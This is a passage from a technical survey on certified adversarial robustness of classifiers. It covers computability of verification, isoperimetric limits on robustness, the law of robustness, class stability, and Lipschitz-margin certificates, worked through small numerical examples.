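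Continuity is now a weaker requirement. If an input has a label, all sufficiently close inputs must have the same one, but inputs close to one with ⊥ can have any labels. A linear classifier that labels the two sides of a hyperplane and returns ⊥ on the hyperplane itself is therefore continuous, and it is computable if the constants in its formula are. More generally, if the scores are computable, a machine can calculate them with increasing precision until one score exceeds all the others by more than the possible error. It stops if and only if the margin is positive. Boche and colleagues also trace the failure of computability to the step from scores to labels, since a network's scores are computable if its constants and the functions in its layers are.

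To check robustness, Crook and colleagues define a function locallyConstant(x, ε, f), which takes an input, a distance and a classifier. They prove that it is computable in R^d and in other spaces whose closed balls are compact. In R^d, for the closed perturbation ball around x, it

- returns 1 if every input in the ball has the same label and none has ⊥
- returns 0 if two inputs in the ball have different labels
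- never answers if some input in the ball has ⊥ and no two inputs have different labels.

This follows the wording of the paper's theorem. An earlier definition in the paper compares x only with other inputs, so it gives no answer when x itself is assigned ⊥, even if both labels occur nearby.

Suppose the classifier in the two-input example returns ⊥ wherever s = 0. At (1, 0), with l2 distances, locallyConstant returns 1 for ε = 0.4 and 0 for ε = 0.6. For ε = 1/2 it never returns, because the ball touches the unlabelled point (1/2, 0) but contains no "minus" input.

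A program can compute this function by running two searches side by side. The first runs the classifier on more and more points of the ball with rational coordinates, looking for different labels. If two labels occur in the ball, each occurs throughout a small open set inside it, which contains rational points, so the search eventually finds both. The second search looks for a proof of robustness. Each time the classifier labels a point, the approximations it has read determine a small ball on which the label is constant. If every real input in the perturbation ball has the same label, finitely many of these small balls cover it, because the perturbation ball is closed and bounded. The program can therefore test finite collections of small balls that share a label until one covers the perturbation ball, which proves that all of its infinitely many inputs have that label. Crook and colleagues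 do not intend such procedures for practical use and make no claims about running time.

A program can also use locallyConstant to find the true radius, but ordinary bisection may run forever, as it would at (1, 0) when it tried ε = 1/2. The program can avoid this by testing two distances at once, such as 0.45 and 0.55. At most one of them can equal the true radius, so at least one run ends, and either answer narrows the range. Crook and colleagues state that the radius is computable if x has a label, some other input has a different label, and every shell around x, however thin, contains an input with a label. These conditions are not quite enough. If a single point at distance 0.3 from x has ⊥ and the nearest different label begins at distance 0.5, locallyConstant gives no answer for any distance from 0.3 to 0.5. The method works when there is no such range of distances without an answer.

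These limits apply when the numbers are given as approximations. In a typical verification task, x, ε and the network's constants are exact rational numbers, which a program can test for equality. Robustness of a ReLU network on an l2 or l∞ ball can then be stated over the real numbers using only addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists". As Crook and colleagues note, a program can decide every statement of this form, although the general procedure takes far too long to be useful. Complete verifiers are therefore possible in principle, even when the ball just touches the boundary. For networks with sigmoid functions, which involve exponentials, a similar result seems to require Schanuel's conjecture about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials.

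Boche and colleagues agree with Crook and colleagues about what machines can do, and the two papers differ mainly in the outputs they allow. Both need the inputs with each label to form a semi-decidable set. Boche and colleagues also require these sets to fill the domain, which is impossible on R^d with more than one label, while Crook and colleagues allow some inputs to belong to none of them. The classifier with a threshold at 1/2 is therefore not computable in Boche and colleagues' sense, but it becomes computable in Crook and colleagues' sense if it returns ⊥ at 1/2. Boche and colleagues explain the contrast between the papers differently, saying that Crook and colleagues start from a computable classifier, which may not exist for a given problem.

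### Returning a set of labels

The set-valued classifiers of Zhou and colleagues keep more information than ⊥ does. In their example from the previous section, the label is c1 up to 0 and c2 above 0. For any non-empty closed set X of inputs, their construction returns the labels that occur in every closed neighbourhood of X, meaning every closed set that contains X in its interior.

For X = {−0.1}, the neighbourhood [−0.15, −0.05] contains only inputs with the label c1, so the result is {c1}. For X = {0}, every neighbourhood contains inputs on both sides of 0, so the result is {c1, c2}. All inputs in the interval [−0.5, 0] have the label c1, but the result is still {c1, c2} because every neighbourhood of the interval extends beyond 0. If the result for a perturbation ball is a single label, every input in the ball and slightly beyond it has that label. Zhou and colleagues prove that this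 map, which they call the tightest robust approximation, is the most precise continuous one.

A machine could produce such a set by starting with all the labels and crossing out those it can exclude. At −0.1 it would cross out c2 after finitely many approximations. At 0 it would never cross out anything, and an observer could not tell that the list was final. On a boundary, the set can be more informative than ⊥ only if there are more than two labels. For example, the machine could still cross out "truck" for an input on the boundary between "cat" and "lynx".

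Zhou and colleagues say that whether the tightest approximation is computable is an open problem in general, and that little is known about how much computation it takes even where it is computable. Computability depends on which classifiers we allow. If the label changes at a non-computable number c, no program can compute the approximation, because we could use its output to compute c by bisection.

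Even if a classifier's scores are computable, the tightest approximation of its labels may not be. Suppose "minus" has the constant score 0 and wins all ties, and the score of "plus" consists of separate bumps on the interval [0, 1], one for each computer program. Bump n has height 2^−(n+t) if program n stops after t steps, and is missing if the program never stops. A machine can compute this score to within 2^−k by running the first k programs for k steps each, since any bump it misses is lower than 2^−k. If program n never stops, all inputs near the centre of the space reserved for bump n have the label "minus", so the tightest approximation there is {minus}. To rule out "plus" there, a machine would have to establish that program n never stops, and Turing proved that no machine can do this for every such program.

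ReLU networks with rational constants do not cause this problem. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and a program can use the regions' equations to calculate which labels occur near an input. Zhou and colleagues explain that, in practice, researchers settle for approximations that may return several labels on a strip of positive width around the boundary.

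### Rounding the input first

Each number in a stored image typically has only 256 possible values, so a program can read the whole input exactly. Boche and colleagues prove that any classifier on a bounded set of integer vectors is computable, because a program can contain a table of all inputs and their labels. The proof does not limit the size of the program, and for images in the CIFAR-10 format, the table would have 256^3072 entries, or about 10^7398. Local robustness is also decidable, since a program can label every stored image in the perturbation ball. But if each of the 3,072 numbers can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, the ball can contain 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780.

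The set of inputs must be finite, not just discrete, to guarantee that a program can check a computable classifier on all of them. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) study classifiers on the natural numbers, where each input can have infinitely many permitted perturbations, and point out that a program may be unable to check whether a computable classifier is correct on all of them. For example, the perturbations of input n could include all pairs (n, t), coded as numbers, where (n, t) has the label 1 if program n stops within t steps and 0 otherwise. A program can compute each label, but no program can decide for every n whether all the pairs have the label 0, because they do exactly when program n never stops.

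If the original input is a real number, rounding may also change its label. Boche and colleagues consider a function f that is not computable and round x to the nearest integer before applying f. They state that, for every sufficiently small ε, no program can determine at each x whether the result is within ε of f(x). This is false for some f. If f is 0 up to 1/2 and 1 above it, and 1/2 itself rounds down, then rounding never changes the label, and a program that always returns "yes" is correct. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, rounding gives the wrong label between 0.3 and 0.5. The correct output is "no" on that interval and "yes" elsewhere, so no program can compute it at every x.

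A robustness certificate can show that rounding an image did not change its label. Rounding a pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 changes it by at most 1/510. A certified l∞ radius of 1/510 or more at the stored image therefore proves that every real-valued image that rounds to it has the same label. This proof does not cover rounding errors in the network's calculations.

### Buridan's principle

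A physical device, such as a camera, converts a continuous quantity to a stored number. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can make a discrete decision about a continuous input within a bounded time. The principle is named after the philosopher Jean Buridan and the problem of a donkey that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

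Suppose the bales are at 0 and 1, and let A_t(x) be the donkey's position at time t if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. If A_t(x) varies continuously with x, it takes every value between 0 and 1, so however large t is, there are starting points from which the donkey has not reached either bale by time t. The argument assumes that physical systems depend continuously on their starting state, whereas the computability results derive continuity from the fact that a machine can read only finitely many approximations. Lamport believes that quantum mechanics provides no way around the principle, but he has no general proof.

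The problem remains even with added noise. Noise prevents anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but if the ball starts in a random position, a vibration may steady it instead of toppling it. Choosing a default action for hard cases does not help either. A driver at a railway crossing who resolves to stop whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross must still decide whether it is unclear. The machine that reads ten approximations and then answers or asks a person always halts, but only because some device has already turned a continuous quantity into the rational number q_10.

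Computer engineers encountered the problem in circuits that check whether a signal from another device has arrived. If the signal is changing at that moment, a wire may carry 2.5 volts, halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, and some circuits may read it as 0 while others read it as 1. Lamport notes that modern computers allow extra time for the decision, since the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. A computer could also wait for as long as the decision takes, which corresponds to allowing ⊥. The decision usually comes quickly, but there is no limit on how long it may take. Most decisions inside a computer avoid the problem because the voltages for 0 and 1 lie in separate ranges, like the intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3) in the earlier example.

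## How much of the input space lies near a decision boundary

An input has no certificate of radius ε if the classifier assigns a different label to some point within ε of it. In high dimensions, such inputs can make up almost the whole input space, even if ε is small compared with the length of a typical input. Inputs exactly on a decision boundary have no certificate of any radius, but they usually have probability zero, so they hardly matter on their own.

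### Widening a set

Suppose the d coordinates of an input are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Take a set of inputs with probability p and widen it by including everything within l2 distance ε of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the widened set has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

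For p = 0.01 and σ = 1, Φ⁻¹(p) is about −2.33. Widening the set by ε = 4.33 raises this to 2.00, and Φ(2.00) is about 0.98. A set that contains 1% of inputs therefore comes within 4.33 of about 98% of them. The formula does not involve the dimension d, but the typical length of an input is √d. In 10 dimensions that length is about 3.2, so a step of 4.33 is longer than a typical input. For d = 3072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length is about 55, and the step is about 8% of it.

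Half-spaces gain probability the most slowly when widened. The half-space x1 ≤ −2.33 has probability 0.01, and widening it by 4.33 gives x1 ≤ 2.00, which has probability 0.98, so the bound is exact. Balls grow faster. In 3,072 dimensions the length of an input varies by only about 0.7 around its mean, so a ball around the origin with probability 0.01 needs widening by only about 3.1 to reach 0.98.

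If the set contains the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and the error rate is 1%, then 98% of inputs lie within 4.33σ of an error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such arguments, which start from a classifier's errors, from limits that hold for every classifier. We can get a limit that holds for every classifier by applying the inequality to the region with each label. If two labels each have probability 1/2, at least 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1 of all inputs lie within ε of an input with the other label, which is 95% for ε = 2σ.

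### Limits for images

Pixel values are not normally distributed, but similar inequalities hold for other distributions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images whose d values lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the images in class c have a probability density of at most U_c, and that the classifier labels every point of the cube and gives label c to at most half of its volume. Then a random image from class c is misclassified, or has a differently labelled point within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

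1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The paper prints −2πε² in the exponent, but its own lemma gives only −πε², which also appears on the project's page at the University of Maryland.)

The region without label c fills at least half the cube, and the proof widens it. The points still outside it are the robust ones, and their volume is tiny. Multiplying this volume by U_c gives an upper bound on the probability that an image from the class is robust.

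If class c is uniform on the cube, U_c = 1, and for ε = 1 the formula gives more than 99%. Two random points of the cube are about 22.6 apart when d = 3072, so a distance of 1 is short. But U_c grows very quickly if the class occupies less of the cube. Suppose it is uniform on a smaller cube, in which each value varies over an interval of length s:

| Side s | U_c | Distance at which the bound exceeds zero | Diagonal of the smaller cube |
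|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 55.4 |
| 0.9 | about 10^141 | 10.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.5 | about 10^925 | 26.0 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 10^3072 | 47.4 | 5.5 |

Shrinking each interval by a tenth makes the theorem uninformative for any ε below 10. Real images are concentrated in a far smaller part of the input space than the shrunken intervals cover, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

The theorem is also weak under l∞, where only distances well below 1 matter. If a classifier checks only whether the first value exceeds 1/2, a fraction 2ε of the cube lies within ε of its boundary, or about 6% for ε = 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues note that their bound for l∞ is close to the best possible.

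Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimension alone does not make images easier to attack. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b². The distance at which every classifier is vulnerable and the length of each image vector both grow by a factor of b, and U_c rises enough to offset the higher dimension. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than classifiers for enlarged digits with 3,136 values, even after training on attacked images. They attribute this to a lower U_c for CIFAR-10. The result is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it, because they did not measure U_c.

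Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, give equal weight to every image of d values that can be stored with b bits per value, instead of assuming a data distribution. They consider any class that contains at most half of these images. For every c > 0, the fraction of images in the class that keep their label under all changes to at most 2 + c√d values is less than 2·exp(−2c²). With d = 3072 and c = 1.5, changing at most 85 values is enough to relabel more than 97% of the class.

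The proof treats images as points of a graph and connects two images if they differ in one value. Any large set in this graph grows quickly when we add its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. A classifier that checks whether the values sum to more than d/2 shows that the order √d is the best possible. The sum typically differs from d/2 by order √d, and changing one value shifts it by at most 1.

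Under l2, the bound depends on the number of bits per value, b. If each value is either 0 or 1, changing 85 of them is an l2 distance of about 9.2. With finer steps, an attacker can change many values slightly, which changes the total more for the same l2 distance. Dai and Gifford prove that fewer than 2·exp(−c²/2) of the images in the class are robust at l2 distance c + 2√d/2^b. For c = 3, less than 3% of the class is again robust, at a distance of 3.4 for 8 bits and closer to 3 as the number of bits grows.

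These bounds apply to people too, if we treat "no label" as the answer for images that look like static. Dai and Gifford point out that drawing lines on a blank background changes few pixels but gives the image a meaning. The main weakness of the bounds is that they weight all images equally. Almost all the images a computer can store look like static, so every photograph of a cat could be among the 3% of its class that is robust.

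*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a more realistic distribution. It assumes that a generator g turns a vector z of independent standard normal variables into an image, and that the image changes by at most L per unit change in z. Any classifier then divides the space of vectors z into regions, to which the Gaussian inequality applies. If no label has probability above 1/2, at least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)) of the images lie within η of a differently labelled image, which is 83% for η = 2L.

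More classes make the limit stricter. With equally likely classes and L = 1, Fawzi and colleagues' general formula guarantees that a quarter of the images have a radius of at most 0.32 for 2 classes, 0.16 for 10 and 0.08 for 1,000. The nearby image with a different label is itself an output of g, so the limit holds even for attackers who can use only natural-looking images. Allowing other images lowers the best achievable radius by at most half. Fawzi and colleagues show this by modifying a classifier so that it first replaces its input with the nearest output of g.

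The experiments used generators with 100 random variables. For CIFAR-10, the theory predicts that for any classifier, a change of 10% of the typical image norm can change the predicted label of a quarter of the images. For a network trained to resist attacks, 0.2% was enough. For SVHN, the figures were 36% in theory and 1.4% for the most robust network tested. The theoretical limits therefore leave a lot of room for more robust classifiers and do not explain why these networks were so easy to fool. The limits also depend on an estimate of the generator's smoothness and on how well its outputs represent real images.

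### Data concentrated on small sets

People recognize images despite small changes, which seems to conflict with the claim that every classifier is vulnerable to such changes. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, resolve the conflict by examining where the data lie. They scale inputs to the unit l2 ball and ask when some classifier can be correct at every point within l2 distance ε of an input, except with probability δ.

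They first prove that the data must be concentrated. Let R be the region with some label, and let S be the set of inputs in R at least ε from its edge. Widening S by ε keeps it inside R, and the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of a widened set from below, gives

volume(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · volume(R) ≤ exp(−dε) · volume(R).

At least one class must therefore have probability at least 1 − δ of falling in such a set. For ε = 0.1 and d = 3072, the set has less than 10^−133 of the region's volume. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because in high dimensions a set can have a tiny volume without being small in diameter. For example, a ball of radius 0.9 has only about 10^−141 of the volume of the unit ball.

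Small volume is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains all but δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of class k's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then assign label k to everything within ε of S_k, except where these regions overlap, and it fails with probability at most δ + γ. If δ and γ are zero, this is essentially the separated-classes theorem from the section on continuity.

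One example avoids the limit that Shafahi and colleagues prove for data on a sphere. Class 1 lies within distance 0.1 of a point P, measured along the sphere, and its density rises without bound towards P, which makes the limit vacuous. Class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary between the classes is robust for most inputs, and moving it to distance 0.75 from P improves robustness further. Every input in class 1 then has a radius of at least 0.65, as do almost all inputs in class 2 when the dimension d is large, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is about 1.57 from P.

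The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists for such data, but not that training will find one. Pal and colleagues stress that the theorem does not contradict the earlier limits, which assume that the data are spread out. The theorem also does not establish whether photographs meet the separation condition. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between images are only indirect evidence that they do.

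Pal and colleagues construct a classifier for data near a union of linear subspaces, with certified regions that are polyhedra instead of balls. They tested it on MNIST images scaled to length 1. Attacks of length 0.4 that stayed inside these polyhedra reduced the accuracy of a randomized smoothing classifier to below 10%, but could not change the new classifier's label. This result does not imply a larger l2 radius, because a polyhedron can extend far in some directions and end close to the input in others. The method assumes that the training images lie exactly on the subspaces.

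### Fitting noisy labels with a smooth function

Isoperimetry also limits how well a small model can fit its training data while remaining smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters and one real output, trained on n examples with d values each. If it fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level allows for the true function, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

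√(nd/p).

They assume that the labels contain noise, that the parameters are not extremely large, and that small changes in the parameters have a limited effect on the output. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant. Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1 satisfy this with c = 1.

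To see where the law comes from, suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. A function with a small Lipschitz constant L is close to its mean almost everywhere, so at a random input it takes the rarer of the values 1 and −1 with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Fitting n labels requires the rarer value at about half the training inputs, which has probability of order exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. Among N candidate functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters behaves like a collection of N functions with log N roughly proportional to p, so a fit is unlikely unless p is at least of order nd/L².

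A model with n(d + 1) parameters can achieve a constant L by storing every training example and placing a smooth bump around it. For MNIST, nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. This gives 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In earlier experiments, networks became robust at between 2 × 10^5 and 3 × 10^6 parameters. By similar reasoning, they estimate that ImageNet needs 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, but they describe the comparison as highly speculative.

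The factor d depends on isoperimetry. For arbitrary distributions on a bounded set, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound of order √(n/p). It also proves a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for every function that fits the data, regardless of its number of parameters. With 50,000 images and d = 3072, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this bound matters only for enormous datasets. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension by Das and colleagues from squared error to a family of losses that includes common classification losses.

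### Class stability

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines the class stability S(f) of a classifier f as the average of the true radius, the distance to the decision boundary, over the data distribution. S(f) is defined for any classifier, however discontinuous, whereas a Lipschitz condition cannot apply directly to labels, which change abruptly. The Lipschitz constant of the scores is not a good substitute, because multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the constant by 10 but changes no label. However, S(f) can be high even when many inputs have a small radius.

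Their generalization bound concerns a finite collection F of classifiers with two labels. It limits the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in F can match random labels on n inputs. If every classifier in F has stability above S, log|F| is at least n, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and some regularity conditions hold, the complexity is at most a constant times the largest of

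- 1/√n
- (√c/S) · √(log|F| / (nd))
- 2·exp(−dS²/(8c)).

If the complexity is low, the error rate on new inputs cannot be much higher than on the training data. log|F| reflects the number of parameters and is about 22p for a model with p parameters of 32 bits each. Higher stability can therefore compensate for a larger model.

In the proof, von Berg and colleagues write the label as the sign of the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. They replace the jump in the sign with a ramp, which gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of order 1/S, and apply Bubeck and Sellke's method to it. The ramp differs from the label only near the boundary, and isoperimetry ensures that few inputs lie there. The signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1 if the domain is convex. The paper assumes only that the domain is path-connected, which can double the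 constant but does not change the form of the result.

The law of robustness follows from this bound. Suppose every classifier in F has an error rate of at least R* on the data distribution, perhaps because the labels are noisy. Then, with high probability, any classifier in F whose training error is a fixed amount below R* has stability at most of order √(c·p/(nd)), where p = log|F|. When p is close to n, this is of order 1/√d. To keep stability from shrinking as d grows, p must be of order nd, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law when the Lipschitz constant does not grow with d.

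However, isoperimetry also limits stability directly. For Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 and a classifier that gives each of two labels to half of them, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the radius exceeds t with probability at most 2(1 − Φ(t√d)). Integrating over t gives a stability of at most √(2/(πd)), or about 0.8/√d, whatever the number of parameters. For d = 3072 this limit is 0.014. Ignoring constants, the new generalization bound improves on the standard one only if the stability S exceeds √(c/d), which is 1/√d here. No evenly split classifier can meet this condition on these inputs, although Von Berg and colleagues call it mild.

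A classifier with higher stability on such inputs must give one label to most of them. It can still fit noisy training labels if it stores the exceptions in small balls around individual examples, which takes about nd parameters. Such a classifier is stable but no more accurate on new inputs than one that always guesses the same label. A classifier can more easily be both stable and accurate if the data form several well-separated clusters, each with its own label. Von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which can have this form.

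Infinite collections of classifiers need a stricter measure than class stability, because a tiny change in a parameter can reverse almost every label. For example, w·tanh(x) changes sign almost everywhere when w goes from slightly above zero to slightly below it. The stricter measure is normalized co-stability. With two labels given by the sign of a score g, it is the average of |g(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant of g. It never exceeds the class stability, because the score must fall to zero before the label can change.

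The experiments used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy, with five random seeds. Both measures of stability generally increased with width, as did test accuracy, which stayed around 50% on CIFAR-10. For eight-layer networks on MNIST, however, stability fell at first as width increased. The narrowest of these networks had trained for up to seven passes through the data and the widest for only two. When all of them trained for seven passes, stability increased with width throughout. On artificial Gaussian data with a high variance, stability fell for the widest networks.

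Von Berg and colleagues estimated each radius by the smallest successful attack within a distance of 2.0, and recorded 2.0 if every attack failed. Attacks succeeded on more than 90% of inputs. They call the resulting averages conservative lower bounds, but a successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, so the averages may be too high, especially if wider networks are harder to attack. The experiments show that stability increases with size, but they do not test whether high stability requires nd parameters, because the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 that reached the required accuracy had about 1.2 to 36 million parameters, while nd is about 154 million.

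## From a Lipschitz score function to a certified radius

A Lipschitz certificate limits how fast a classifier's scores change as the input moves. The labels of a non-constant classifier on R^d cannot satisfy such a limit, because they jump when a different class gets the largest score. The label cannot change while the leading score is still the largest, so its lead over the other scores and the limit on how fast they change give a minimum distance the input must move to change the label.

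### The margin theorem

Let F(x) be the vector of scores at x, and suppose it is L-Lipschitz in l2:

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

If the label at x is c and the margin is m, every input closer to x than

m / (√2·L)

also has the label c.

To prove this, suppose the input moves by δ, and let a be the change in c's score and b the change in the score of a rival j. The lead of c over j changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), the size of a − b is at most √2·√(a² + b²). Here √(a² + b²) is at most the length of the whole change in F, which is at most L‖δ‖. The lead was at least m, so it is still at least m − √2·L‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m/(√2·L). This holds for every rival, so c keeps the largest score.

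Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) use the theorem in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the leading score falls and the rival's score rises at the same rate. At a distance of exactly m/(√2·L), the two scores may tie.

Brau and colleagues give a general certified radius for l_p distances on both inputs and scores. It is m/(2^(1/q)·L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for l1, √2 for l2, and 2 for l∞. It is 2 for l∞ because both scores can change by the full L‖δ‖ in opposite directions.

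We can often do better by bounding each score difference separately. If F_c − F_j changes by at most L_cj per unit of distance, the label is constant within the smallest of the values

(F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / L_cj

over all rivals j. The theorem's proof shows that L_cj is never more than √2·L, and it can be much less if two scores tend to rise and fall together. Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate a bound on L_cj for networks whose last layer is linear. If w_c and w_j are that layer's weights for the two labels, and the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant K, then L_cj is at most K‖w_c − w_j‖. Labels with similar weights, as "cat" and "lynx" might have, therefore get a small constant.

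In the two-input example, the first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which multiplies the length of every input change by exactly √2. ReLU never increases a distance, and adding h1 and h2 multiplies the length of a change by at most √2, so the score difference s has the Lipschitz bound L = √2 · √2 = 2. The margin is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 2), so this bound certifies a radius of 1/2 at each input. That is the true radius at (1, 0), but the true radius at (0, 2) is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

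The theorem for score vectors gives a radius of only 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, because it allows for an increase in the other label's score, even though the score of "minus" is always 0. Subtracting s/2 from both scores keeps the labels and margins the same. The new score vector (s/2, −s/2) has Lipschitz constant √2, so the radius is again 1/2.

### Global and local constants

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the input space. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one output is the largest gradient norm on any piece. A straight line between two inputs crosses finitely many pieces, and the function changes by at most that norm per unit of distance on each of them. When distances between inputs are measured in l_p, the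 gradient is measured in the dual norm l_q, with q as above.

The gradient of s is (2, 0) where both hidden units are positive, (1, 1) or (1, −1) where only one is, and zero where neither is. The l2 norms are 2, √2 and 0, so the exact global Lipschitz constant is 2. The certificate at (0, 2) is too small because it uses this constant, and the gradient norm reaches 2 only in a different region.

A local Lipschitz constant bounds the change only between inputs in a given set, here a ball around x. In the ball of radius 1/√2 around (0, 2), x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each change by at most √2 · 1/√2 = 1 from their values at the center. The first therefore stays between 1 and 3 and the second between −3 and −1, so h1 is positive and h2 is zero throughout the ball. The local constant is √2, and dividing the margin by it gives 1/√2, the true radius.

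A local Lipschitz constant applies only inside its ball, so a radius certified with it cannot exceed the ball's radius. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) introduced the certificate that accounts for this limit. For a ball of radius R around x, let L_cj(R) be the largest norm of the gradient of F_c − F_j in the ball. The label is constant within a radius equal to the smaller of R and the smallest ratio (F_c(x) − F_j(x))/L_cj(R) over classes j ≠ c, and we can choose R to maximize this radius. The proof integrates the gradient along the segment from x to the changed input. It assumes differentiable scores, but the argument about pieces extends it to ReLU networks.

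At (0, 2), any R from 1/√2 to √2 gives the exact radius. A smaller ball limits the certificate to R, and a larger one includes part of the piece with slope 2, which reduces the certificate to 1/2. The difference is greater at (−5, 0), where both hidden units are zero and s = −1:

| Input | Margin | Certificate from the global constant | Best local certificate | True l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
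| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (−5, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 3.54 | 4.24 |

The score is flat within 3.54 of (−5, 0), so the label cannot change there. The boundary is another 0.71 away, but a larger ball would include sloping pieces, and the certificate would apply their steepness to the whole path, including the flat part.

Hein and Andriushchenko expected an ideal robust classifier to have nearly constant scores over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. The transitions alone determine the global Lipschitz constant, so local constants can be much smaller elsewhere. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. They derived the local bounds only for kernel methods, which compare an input with the training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer. Deeper networks would require a separate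 calculation for almost every path through the network.

*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) uses the piece that contains x. Dividing the top label's lead over a rival by the slope of the difference between their scores gives the distance to the plane where they would tie if the piece's formula held everywhere. If the nearest input with a different label lies in the same piece, as it does at (1, 0) and (0, 2), the smallest such distance is a valid radius. If that input lies outside the piece, the distance to the piece's edge is a safe radius.

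### Bounds for trained networks

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants takes little compute and always gives an upper bound, but the bound is usually loose because the worst change for one layer may not produce the worst change for the next. In the two-input example under l∞, moving both inputs by ε changes x1 + x2 by 2ε, so the first layer can double a change. The output layer can double it again if h1 and h2 both change by the full amount. The product is 4, which gives a radius of 1/4 at (1, 0) and (0, 2). However, a step that changes x1 + x2 by 2ε leaves x1 − x2 unchanged, so the two doublings cannot happen together. The exact constant is 2, which gives the true radius of 1/2 at both inputs.

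Errors in the layers' constants also multiply. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that earlier work used the constant 1 for the sigmoid, although its steepest slope is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, correcting this would make the certified radius about a million times larger.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of looseness in the certificate for a small image classifier with ordinary training. The layer product was about 40 times the global constant, and the global constant was 1.13 times the local one. The smallest successful attack was 1.82 times as large as the certificate from the local constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median attack distance was 0.97. They estimated the global and local constants from the largest gradients they could find, and these estimates may be too low. If so, the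 layer product accounts for less of the gap than the factor of 40 suggests. When they trained the same kind of network to have a small bound and large margins, the layer product was 1.42 times the global constant.

A large margin does not guarantee a large certified radius if the Lipschitz constant is also large. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers at one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. At the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 certifies a radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

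Semidefinite programming gives tighter upper bounds by considering the layers together. Zhou and colleagues credit this approach to Fazlyab and colleagues and to Hashemi and colleagues. If the input to a ReLU changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so v(u − v) ≥ 0. The method finds the smallest L for which a weighted sum of these inequalities, with non-negative weights, implies that the squared change in the score is at most L²‖δ‖². This is a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which standard solvers can handle. The bound is valid because every actual change in the network satisfies the inequalities, but it can be loose because they also allow combinations of changes that the network cannot produce.

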